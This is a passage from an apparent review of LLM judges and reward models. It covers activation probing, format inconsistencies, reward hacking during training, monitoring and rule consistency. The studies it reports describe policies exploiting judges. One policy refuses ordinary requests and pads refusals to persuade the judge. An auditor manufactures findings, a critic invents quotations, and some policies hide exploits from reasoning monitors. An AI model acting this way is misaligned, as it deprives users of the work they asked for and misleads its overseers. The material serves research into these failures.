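If misleading comparisons are the cause, probes should offer no advantage when a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on two sets of human scores in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha, with 80 scores each. On Samiksha, the average correlation with the human scores was −0.006 for the judges' own scores and 0.017 for the probe. On Pariksha, the figures were 0.013 and −0.053. Mukherjee and Sitaram count this as a successful prediction because the probe gained nothing. However, the judges'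 own scores were also unrelated to the human ones, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be if the judges had been reasonably good at the task. The probe may have had too little data, or the activations may have held nothing useful about these answers.

### Where in the network the verdict forms

Mukherjee and Sitaram patched activations in 41 judges whose layers they could edit. At each of ten depths, they replaced the activations at the verdict position with those from a run in which the two answers were swapped. They recorded the earliest depth at which this switched the verdict in more than half of 8 to 12 test pairs. The median depth was 58% of the way through the network, whereas the eventual verdict first appeared in the logit lens at a median of 91%. In a 40-layer judge, these depths are roughly layers 23 and 36. Patching switched the verdict at an earlier depth than the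 lens first showed it in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements.

The middle layers already hold enough information to switch the verdict, in a form that later layers can use but the lens can't read. An auditor who relied on the lens alone would conclude that the verdict forms in much later layers. Testing ten depths on a dozen pairs locates the verdict only roughly, and it may form gradually over several layers. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, the corresponding depth was 0.9 to 1.0.

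Editing also reveals some sources of bias. Attention heads move information between tokens. Disabling the few heads most involved in position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Disabling heads that Mukherjee and Sitaram had selected on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. They also found a pattern in the activations that carries length bias. Removing it changed their measure of the bias from 0.41 to −0.11, but the judge's agreement with human labels did not change.

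Attribution, a method that needs less computation, calculates how much each component adds directly to the final score, but it is a poor guide to causes. Across the 41 judges, ranking components by attribution had a correlation of only 0.31 with ranking them by the effect of disabling them. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found no useful relationship in two scalar reward models either, with average correlations of −0.256 and −0.027. Attribution misses indirect effects, where a component adds almost nothing to the score itself but changes what several later components do. Mukherjee and Sitaram estimate that 82% of the biased effect in their judges was indirect. A diagram of attributions could therefore mislead an auditor much as a plausible reasoning trace could.

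### Why scores depend on the answer format

A judge can give contradictory answers when only the format changes. Feldhus and colleagues showed Gemma-3-12B two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

The study covers Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). In the five tasks, the models judge whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one statement follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same thing, how positive a Yelp review is, and how helpful an answer from RewardBench is. Only the last task resembles what a generative reward model does, though the model rates one answer instead of comparing two.

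Each task had a version with ratings from 1 to 5 and a version with categories, usually yes and no. Feldhus and colleagues paired items that deserved opposite judgements and estimated which connections inside the model carried the difference. To measure small changes, they used the expected rating, an average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities:

expected rating = Σ r × P(r)

If a judge gives 3 a probability of 0.6 and 4 a probability of 0.4, it prints "3" but its expected rating is 3.4. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference. For comparison, the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections.

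They then compared the connections behind the two formats. They call the shared connections, which are mostly in the middle and late layers, the Latent Evaluator. The others are Task Formatters, which turn the judgement into a number or a word. In Gemma-3-12B's grammar task, 3 of the 17 attention heads served both formats, 9 served only ratings, and 5 served only yes-or-no answers. On this account, the boy-and-lake contradiction arises because different output branches turn the same judgement into a rating and a yes-or-no answer.

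To test this, they recorded the Latent Evaluator's activations while a model gave a good item 5 out of 5. They then inserted those activations into the same model as it answered the categorical question about a bad item. If the shared part carries the judgement, the answer should switch to the positive category. The table shows how often it did, in percent. An asterisk marks results based on 26 or fewer pairs.

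| Task | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 14B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Gemma 3, 12B | Gemma 3, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Entailment | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| RewardBench answers | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

Qwen2.5-7B fits the theory very well. The other results are mostly negative, and in 16 of the 24 combinations fewer than half of the answers switched. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to Task Formatters that don't work with the inserted pattern, especially when there are three possible categories, as in the entailment task. They acknowledge that in these cases the shared part may also depend on the format.

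The steering experiments leave the same doubt. Steering with an activation pattern taken from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average entailment rating from 2.75 to 4.94, so some of the judgement carries over between tasks. But a pattern taken from yes-or-no similarity questions lowered the same model's average similarity rating from 2.86 to 2.08 instead of raising it. This could be because the output branch is faulty or because the model represents the judgement differently for each format.

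The study gives good evidence that output formatting contributes to inconsistent scores, and weaker evidence that one stable judgement underlies those scores in every model. An operator who switches from ratings to yes-or-no verdicts may therefore get different results even if nothing else about the judge has changed. Reading the internal judgement directly offers little help so far. On RewardBench, the internal signal tracked human labels slightly better than the printed rating in four of the five models, but the expected rating, which can be calculated from the output probabilities alone, did better still in four of the five.

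### When the judgement takes hundreds of tokens

Measuring a judge that reasons first is different from measuring one that answers right away, partly because its output can be much longer. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small judges, compares quick verdicts of up to 10 tokens with reasoned verdicts of up to 8,192. Models that always think before answering used up the 10 tokens before giving a verdict.

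When a judge gives its verdict without first writing a reasoning trace, researchers know which position to examine. A 300-token trace in a 40-layer judge produces 12,000 activation vectors, one per token per layer, and the decision could form in any of them. Later layers can also retrieve the same information from the trace again, so patching only the last position may have no effect. The depth of 0.58 therefore doesn't show when a judge that writes a trace reaches its decision.

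A probe at the end of the trace may only detect what the trace has already stated. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, placed probes at four points in the reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about the same as a classifier that used only the text (0.631). At the end, the score jumped to 0.976. An auditor who tested only the end would have learned almost nothing about how the model reached its decision.

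A probe applied before the first word of reasoning avoids this problem because there is no trace yet to copy from. For yes-or-no questions, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple probe made by averaging the activations for each eventual answer and subtracting one average from the other. The probe measures how closely a new case's activations point in the resulting direction. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used early probes on models deciding whether to call an external tool. In some cases, they could predict the decision before the model wrote any reasoning. Steering the activations switched between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. The experiments were not on judges, but if judges behave the same way, their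 traces could justify verdicts that formed before the reasoning began.

How early a probe can detect a model's answer also seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined two large reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. On easier questions that mainly required recall, probes identified the final answer long before a second model could find it in the text. On harder, graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model improved together in DeepSeek-R1, as they would if the model was using its written reasoning to reach the answer. Probes on a single token did little better than chance throughout, and only probes that combined activations from many tokens worked. A probe designed for quick verdicts could therefore fail on a reasoning trace even when the activations contain the information.

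Early success can also mislead, because a probe that finds "A" halfway through a trace may have found a decision or only the next few words, and auditors need to test for both. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied a general model that weighed several candidate answers in writing. Just before the model named a wrong candidate on the way to the right one, a probe could predict that wrong candidate in 96.6% of cases, but the final answer in only 22.1%, close to chance. Similarly, if an egg judge is about to write "Answer B adds some useful tips", a probe might detect B even though the judge will choose A. With a different model, task and type of probe, Han and colleagues found that the final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate mentioned.

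Some gaps between a judge's reasoning and its verdict are visible without a probe. In one condition of *Cherry-pick Override*, judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side in 27 cases that the dataset labelled as conflicting, and in 18 of them its list included evidence for the other side. This doesn't prove that the verdict ignored the list, since one side may have been stronger, but it gives an auditor specific cases to check.

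### Probes as a live check

A probe takes very little compute to run. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe for a 24-billion-parameter judge has 41 parameters and needs two passes through the judge, one for each answer order. Developers could use it to flag verdicts that differ from its prediction, or to send cases to a person when its confidence is low. On six of the eight benchmarks they tested, the probe's confidence was a better guide to which cases to trust than the judge's own confidence, most clearly on LLMBar.

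The cases the system can settle are often the easy ones. When required to reach at least 90% precision, it automatically decided all of RewardBench 2 and 88% of the easy RewardBench cases, but it referred every case in the hard, subjective sets to a person. That is sensible for a safety check, but developers use judges mostly because people can't review all of those cases.

An operator using a probe would need labelled examples from its own service, and probably new ones whenever the mix of requests or the style of the answers changed, because probes often transfer poorly to new data. A probe that Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on LLMBar lost 29 points when they applied it to RewardBench 2. When they trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth, the probe beat the judge's verdict in only one of eight attempts. Probes trained on other judges improved an unfamiliar judge's accuracy on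 LLMBar by about 8 points without labels for that judge, but slightly reduced it on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

An operator also needs access to the judge's activations, which rules out judges available only through a company's interface. A developer with its own model has that access, but every update to the weights may change the activations the probe relies on. This would be a particular problem for a system like DeepSeek-V4, where the judge is also the policy and so changes throughout training.

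When human labels are scarce but the judge's activations are available, probes may be more useful for preparing training data than for live checks. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small policy on LLMBar preferences labelled in three ways. On 80 test pairs, the policy picked the better answer 46.3% of the time when trained on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels, and 82.5% when trained on human labels. On RewardBench 2, where the judge's verdicts were already good, the probe's labels added only 1 to 3 points.

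The main limitation of a preference probe for interpretability is that its output is as hard to explain as a scalar reward model's. The two are very similar, because the probe is a linear classifier that turns a language model's activations into a preference. If the probe and the judge disagree, an operator knows that something may be wrong, but not what, or whether the problem is in the probe or the judge. To check whether a trace is faithful, a probe would need labels showing which features changed the verdict in controlled tests, and human preferences can't provide those.

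## What happens when a model is trained against the judge

Most of the tests described so far run a judge on answers collected in advance. In training, the policy writes the answers and learns to write ones that get more reward. Suppose the egg judge overrates any answer that mentions altitude, since water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. If 2 answers in a test set of 1,000 mention altitude, this flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But once a policy mentions altitude and gets extra reward for it, it will do so more often, perhaps until every recipe mentions it. The traces might sound sensible throughout, because the judge would be crediting each answer for considering something that does affect cooking time.

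OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one of the company's reward signals, which was meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, the signal tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit also spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI applied the reward only when training with that personality. OpenAI doesn't say whether a generative reward model produced this signal, but any reward with a consistent preference could have the same effect.

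### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that the judge overrates. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share showing the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

Their runs used 256 answers per step. If 2% of them show a pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3 wrongly rewarded answers per step. A pattern that the judge always accepts but the policy never writes has an exposure of zero.

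Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen policy on mathematics problems against seven judges and tracked 14 known kinds of worthless answer. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs, and each time it began with the kind that had the highest exposure. The kind the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of the 12.

The judge's ordinary accuracy did not help predict exploitation. The researchers compared predictors by AUROC, which here is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Exposure scored 0.974 and accuracy scored 0.379. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a related judge with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one.

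All the exploitation happened on hard problems, and the way Group Relative Policy Optimization calculates advantages helps to explain why. In these runs, if the judge accepts six answers out of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +0.54. If it accepts only one, that answer gets about +2.47. On a problem that the policy can rarely solve, the one accepted answer may well be a worthless one that the judge passed by mistake.

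Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples of them, so these runs don't show how often ordinary training goes wrong. Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers showed any of the 14 patterns, and training without planting them led to no exploitation within 300 steps.

A policy can also fool a judge with answers that look normal. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports experiments in which small policies were trained on school mathematics against judges that answer yes or no without writing any reasoning or seeing the correct answer. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the acceptance rate for one policy's test answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy ended where it had started. The larger judge still accepted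 a fluent solution from another policy that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

### Policies trained by reasoning and non-reasoning judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring holds up better when a model is trained against it. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the reference judge in place of human annotators. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges learned from the scores alone. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning traces as well as its scores, then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for scoring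 close to it.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies, including one that started from Llama-3.1-8B. During training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 separate test prompts, but these scores did not affect the training. The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set (100 is perfect and 0 is chance) and what happened to the policies trained on their rewards.

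| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Reference judge's scores for the policy late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Rose |

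Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. When non-reasoning judges trained the policies, the reference judge's scores rose and then fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. A larger judge delayed the fall, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply from somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps.

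Agreement on fixed answers would not have predicted these results. The policy trained against the judge with the highest agreement in the table failed. The policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge appeared to succeed, even though that judge had lower agreement than the 14B judge without reasoning.

### How the policy scored 89.6%

The Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge also did well on Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. On creative writing, this 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 scored 89.6%, close to o3's 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5's 85.2%.

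Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of the policy's answers by hand and found that it consistently declined ordinary requests and added text meant to convince the judge that declining was correct. For example, one user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed, and the policy did not write it.

The reference judge gave this answer a 9. According to its trace, the request was not allowed, the refusal was correct and clearly explained, and the answer contained nothing adversarial. The reasoning is orderly but rests on a false premise taken from the answer. An auditor who read only the trace would probably approve it, but anyone who compared the request with the answer could see that the user got nothing. The judge already had instructions to look for manipulation and mark it down. Liu and colleagues rewrote those instructions to target this behaviour specifically,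 but the judge still missed it.

Three judges had therefore approved of this policy's answers: the Qwen judge that trained it, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The first two were not independent, because the Qwen judge was trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and was given different instructions, but it had much the same weakness. Agreement between judges is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. Training rewards a policy for exploiting its judge's mistakes, and other judges that share those mistakes will tend to approve of the same answers.

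The second benchmark did give some warning. The same policy scored only 39.1% on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, which are mostly technical, and policies that started from two Qwen models didn't match its results. But a Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again by manipulating the judge.

Reasoning judges are much more effective by the reference judge's standard, as Liu and colleagues conclude, but by the end of training the policy was exploiting the reference judge's errors too, so its rising scores don't show that its answers were getting better. The imitation stage may have passed on gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that the same answers exploited both the small judge and the large one. This would explain why the reference scores fell when the reasoning judges had skipped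 that stage. Some of the slow early rise may be real improvement, but confirming that would require human ratings of the answers from those steps.

### A thinking model that failed to check itself

The Qwen judges differed in size and training as well as in whether they reasoned. *Thinking Reward Models Have a Self-Blind Spot*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes a closer comparison of three reward models trained on the same data. One was a scalar model, one generated a score with no reasoning, and one wrote out its reasoning against a rubric before scoring.

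The researchers made six superficial changes to the same set of answers. Five lowered the scores from all three models. The sixth raised only the thinking model's score, by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30).

They then asked the thinking model whether the answer was an attempt to game it. This check raised the scores of altered answers by 0.25 points and those of genuine answers by 0.21. An altered answer that had scored 8.54 now scored 8.79, above the genuine one. The two increases are close, so the safest conclusion is that the check didn't help.

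A separate classifier, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on about 1,400 examples, found the change easily. Its AUROC for telling altered answers from genuine ones was 0.973. The thinking model's own score, used as a detector, had an AUROC of 0.420, which is worse than guessing. The comparison was uneven, however, because the classifier had been trained to spot this change, while the thinking model had been trained to rate quality. The thinking model might have learned to spot it too if it had been trained on the same 1,400 examples.

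The paper attributes the failure to after-the-fact rationalisation, meaning that the thinking model's written rubric doesn't determine its score. The measurements don't establish this, because they show which changes moved the score but not whether the trace played a part. The answer-only model provides some evidence against it. If the trace had no influence, the two models might be expected to share the weakness, but only the thinking model was affected. This isn't conclusive, because the models were trained separately. As with the label tests, an auditor would have to intervene to test the explanation, for instance by giving the thinking model an altered answer with the trace it wrote for the original and checking whether the score still rose.

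### Whether reasoning protects a judge

The thinking model's result is consistent with an older study. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested verifiers, which are judges that check mathematical answers, and found that those that write reasoning tended to be easier to fool than those that give a direct decision. The most robust direct-decision verifier also resisted exploitation when the researchers trained a policy against it. Lyu and colleagues trained policies against a smaller, related verifier, and those policies never exploited it either.

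The best evidence in favour of reasoning comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash policy on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge reasoned step by step, but the policy still learned to exploit it. The reward rose while the policy's accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were correct. Although the judge received no training, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, because the policy had learned to write answers that drew less scrutiny.

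When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited it faster. Similarly, among the Qwen judges, the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, still led to reward hacking, but it was less severe than with its non-reasoning counterpart. Judges trained on traces averaging 43 tokens also did worse than those trained on traces averaging 982.

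Reasoning therefore seems to slow exploitation without preventing it, at least when the policy wins by making ordinary mistakes that a careful reader could catch. It may also give the policy another way to exploit the judge, because a judge that thinks at length about an answer has more opportunity to adopt the answer's claims. That would explain both the thinking model's weakness and the 9 for the missing essay, but none of these studies tests it directly. A reasoning trace does not guarantee that a judge will resist exploitation, as the collapse of the policy trained with RRM-32B showed.

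### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Some developers hope that comparisons will be harder to game than single scores. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, report encouraging results from Anthropic. They trained an auditor, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that questions other models to find unwanted behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation alone. One was based on how concerning the findings were, and the other was a yes-or-no reward for investigating models whose instructions contained a planted behaviour. The auditor gamed both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

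They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same planted behaviour in the same scenario, an approach they describe as "more robust". They also had to include models with no planted behaviour, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. The best version scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also did well on harder test models that had learned their hidden behaviour through fine-tuning.

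In the DeepMind experiments, though, the policy exploited pairwise rewards faster than single scores, and the manipulative Llama policy that scored 86.2% on hard prompts was trained against a pairwise judge. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. If two solutions to a mathematics problem are both wrong, a pairwise judge must still reward one of them, and it will probably choose the more convincing one. Two investigations of the same model may differ in quality even if neither is complete, so a forced choice does less harm. But Anthropic's successful version also included models with nothing planted, so the pairwise format may not be the only reason it worked.

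### What an external check adds

The 3-billion-parameter classifier shows that a small outside model can find a change that the reward model misses, with little compute, but it also raises false alarms. At a setting that flags 10% of genuine answers, it caught 94.6% of the altered ones. If 10 answers in 1,000 were altered, it would flag about 9 of them along with 99 genuine ones. If flagged answers got no reward, training would penalise about eleven good answers for every manipulative one. Flags may be more useful as a warning, since a sudden rise would give developers a reason to check what the policy was doing.

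In Lyu and colleagues' terms, a detector like this classifier lowers the exposure of only the patterns it recognises. When they blocked one pattern with a fixed rule in each of four runs, the policy exploited a different one every time. If the detector's output also feeds into the reward, the policy is trained against the detector too and may learn to get past both it and the judge.

Kenton and colleagues dealt with this by training a critic alongside the policy. The critic, a second copy of the policy, argued against each solution and received more reward when the judge rejected it. With the trained critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Untrained critics did no better than no critic. But the trained critic could also game the judge. Before the researchers limited the length of its critiques,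 it won almost every time by writing very long ones, and against the weakened judge it invented quotations.

A monitor can instead read the policy's own reasoning for signs of an exploit. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) found in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* that policies trained by reinforcement learning often exploited a reward without mentioning the exploit in their reasoning, so the monitor missed many cases. They deliberately chose exploits that need no reasoning, which makes this a hard test for a monitor.

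Biddulph and Carroll had more success with an optimiser that rewrites a model's instructions to earn more reward, without changing its weights. The new instructions often described the exploit in plain language, and removing those passages reduced the exploitation. A developer could run such an optimiser against a judge before training to see what the judge overrates. It might still miss flaws that a policy would find later, and in most of the experiments it had been told to look for exploits.

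These checks don't replace reading some of the policy's answers alongside the requests. Liu and colleagues found the behaviour behind the 89.6% by doing this, after their reference judge had rated that behaviour favourably.

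## Setting criteria and tracing errors in a live system

Operators run a judge every day on unlabelled cases and have to correct it when it rewards the wrong thing. To do that, they need edits to the criteria to take effect, and they need the judge to give the same case the same verdict every time. They also need to trace errors to something a person can fix, and the judge has to be cheap enough to run on every answer.

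### One rule alone and the same rule among 57

In the earlier example, the cookery site's owners added one line to their judge's instructions, but real instructions can be far longer. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, contains 57 rules even in simplified form. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study from November, tested whether a judge applies a rule the same way when it appears alone as when it appears among the other 56.

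The researchers used six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and 500 exchanges between a user and an AI. Each judge answered yes, no or unsure to whether the AI's reply broke the rules. It answered once for each rule, in a separate call that showed only that rule, and once with all the rules shown together. The researchers repeated every call five times.

In one exchange, a parent asks whether it is safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep, and wants a plain yes or no. The AI replies that melatonin is generally safe for short-term use, gives a dose range, and says "I'd probably try it for a few weeks". One of the 57 rules requires the AI to provide information without giving regulated advice. When Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only that rule, it found a violation because the doses and the personal recommendation amounted to medical advice. It raised the same worry when it saw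 all 57 rules, but reduced it to "a minor concern about missing a safety disclaimer" and found no violation of any rule.

The other judges behaved similarly. Depending on the judge, violation rates differed significantly in the full set for 37 to 45 of the 57 rules, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. Many of the largest changes were on style rules, such as being concise or warm. But the judges also became more lenient on rules that OpenAI places at the highest level of authority, including staying within an agreed scope of autonomy and preventing imminent harm.

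To measure the effect on whole verdicts, Liao and colleagues count yes as 1, unsure as ½ and no as 0. A judge is consistent on an exchange if

verdict on the whole set = highest verdict on any single rule

With two rules, the judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges. With all 57, the figure was 40% to 80%.

Part of that growth may come from false alarms accumulating over separate calls. Suppose a judge wrongly flags each rule 1% of the time when it sees the rule alone, and never does so when it sees the full set. Two separate calls would then produce at least one false alarm in 2% of exchanges, and 57 calls would do so in 44%, even though the judge was no worse at applying any one rule. The rule-by-rule comparison of violation rates is better evidence because false alarms don't accumulate in it.

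The difference arose in how the judges applied each rule, not in how they combined their findings. When they had to list a verdict for every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list.

The Model Spec doesn't come with correct verdicts to check against, so the study can't determine which reading is correct. Liao and colleagues treat the leniency as a danger, though they note that lawyers also read a statute as a whole. A judge that sees only one rule may apply it too readily. For example, Gemma-4-31B evaluated a reply to a user who felt unreal and wanted proof of being alive. The reply suggested gently touching the back of the throat to trigger the gag reflex. After long deliberation, the judge leaned towards calling this a failure to prevent imminent harm, which seems harsh.

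Other cases are harder to excuse. One reply urged a "buzzed" passenger to drive instead of her drunker husband. When GPT-OSS-120B was shown only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, it reasoned that the reply encouraged impaired driving. When shown the full set of rules, it wrote only "It's encouraging safe behavior. Not violating." about that rule. An auditor could see from the trace that the judge barely considered the rule. The Claude example is harder to audit because Anthropic and OpenAI release only summaries of their models' reasoning.

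The inconsistency is a problem for an operator whichever interpretation is right. Adding a line about helpful tips might change how strictly the judge applies an old line about cooking times, and the operator couldn't tell from the instructions.

### Prompting, training and clearer rules

When not told to consider every rule, the judges differed widely in how they covered the list. Olmo-3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B usually went through all of it but sometimes focused on one rule and left out the rest, while Muse-Glimmer-30B seemed to pick rules at random. Liao and colleagues therefore required a written verdict on each rule before the overall one. This reduced inconsistency in Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna but increased it in Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5.

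Restoring OpenAI's ranking of the rules, which settles conflicts between them, also had mixed effects. It helped Gemma, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna, made no significant difference to Olmo, and again made Muse-Glimmer and Claude worse. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of exchanges, even when the researchers counted only missed violations of the highest-ranking rules and violations that no single-rule verdict supported.

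Further training with Group Relative Policy Optimization worked better. It rewarded Gemma when its verdict on the whole set matched the result of its earlier rule-by-rule verdicts. On exchanges held back from training, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained judge changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, so it had not simply rewritten the rule-by-rule verdicts to fit. The average length of its reasoning also grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens.

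This training made the judge more consistent but not necessarily more correct. If Gemma was too strict when it saw one rule at a time, it learned to be too strict with the whole set as well. Liao and colleagues say training in the opposite direction would be equally valid and that developers should make the choice openly. They did not test how a more consistent judge affects a policy trained on its rewards.

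RuleForge changes the rules and leaves the judge as it is. One model rewrites the rules, and another searches for cases where the new version is still ambiguous, measured by how much a panel of judges disagrees. With the two best rewritten sets, 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges went from inconsistent to consistent, while 4.0% went from consistent to inconsistent. Both sets had gained rules about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply.

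RuleForge's results come from Gemma, which had also benefited from OpenAI's ranking. Rewritten rules might not help Muse-Glimmer or Claude, for which the ranking backfired. A person also has to check that the rewritten rules still mean what the operator intended.

An operator can avoid the problem by showing the judge one rule per call, as many rule-based training systems already do. Editing one rule then doesn't affect the others. But the judge can no longer weigh one rule against another unless the operator states the exceptions explicitly. Each answer also needs a separate call for every rule, so scoring 4,096 answers against 57 rules takes 233,472 calls.

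Changing the judge can also change what a rule means in practice. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* describes a test that used 5,000 real conversations and 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the judges disagreed in more than half of the conversations.

### The same verdict on the same input

An operator investigating a disputed verdict will usually run the case again. Developers try to make reruns match by fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero. The model should then always choose the most probable next token.

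These precautions don't quite work. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four judges with them in place, running each judge ten times on identical inputs through Google's cloud service. For two benchmarks, the table shows the percentage of cases in which two runs gave different verdicts on the same pair of answers. The last column gives each judge's average score, out of 10, on a third benchmark where it graded single answers.

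| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average score, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94 | 5.29 | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16 | 9.71 | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57 | – | 7.64 |

Newer models have overtaken all four, but the four show how widely consistency can vary between models. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict about 40 times as often as Haiku 4.5 on the same cloud service. Ayyagari suspects that the variation comes from how cloud servers group requests, which can alter the rounding in a model's arithmetic, but did not test this.

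Gemini gave the same verdict on every run in 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. In the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. These are probably close calls, and they are also the cases people are likely to dispute. An operator who reran one of them would get a different verdict about two times in five, and the new trace might support the other answer.

The changes largely cancelled out in the totals. No candidate model moved from beating the baseline to losing to it, or the reverse, in any rerun. Random errors in a reward should similarly tend to average out over a long training run, but averaging does little to help an operator who has to explain one verdict.

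Fixing the judge's version removes a different source of change. Moving the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 reversed the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs of candidate models on Arena-Hard and lowered the average MT-Bench score by 0.69. If an operator accepted only answers that scored 8 or more, the update alone could change which ones passed. Keeping the old version isn't always possible. Ayyagari had planned to include an earlier Gemini Pro model, but the platform withdrew it during the study. An operator who rents a judge may therefore be unable to rerun last year's evaluations.

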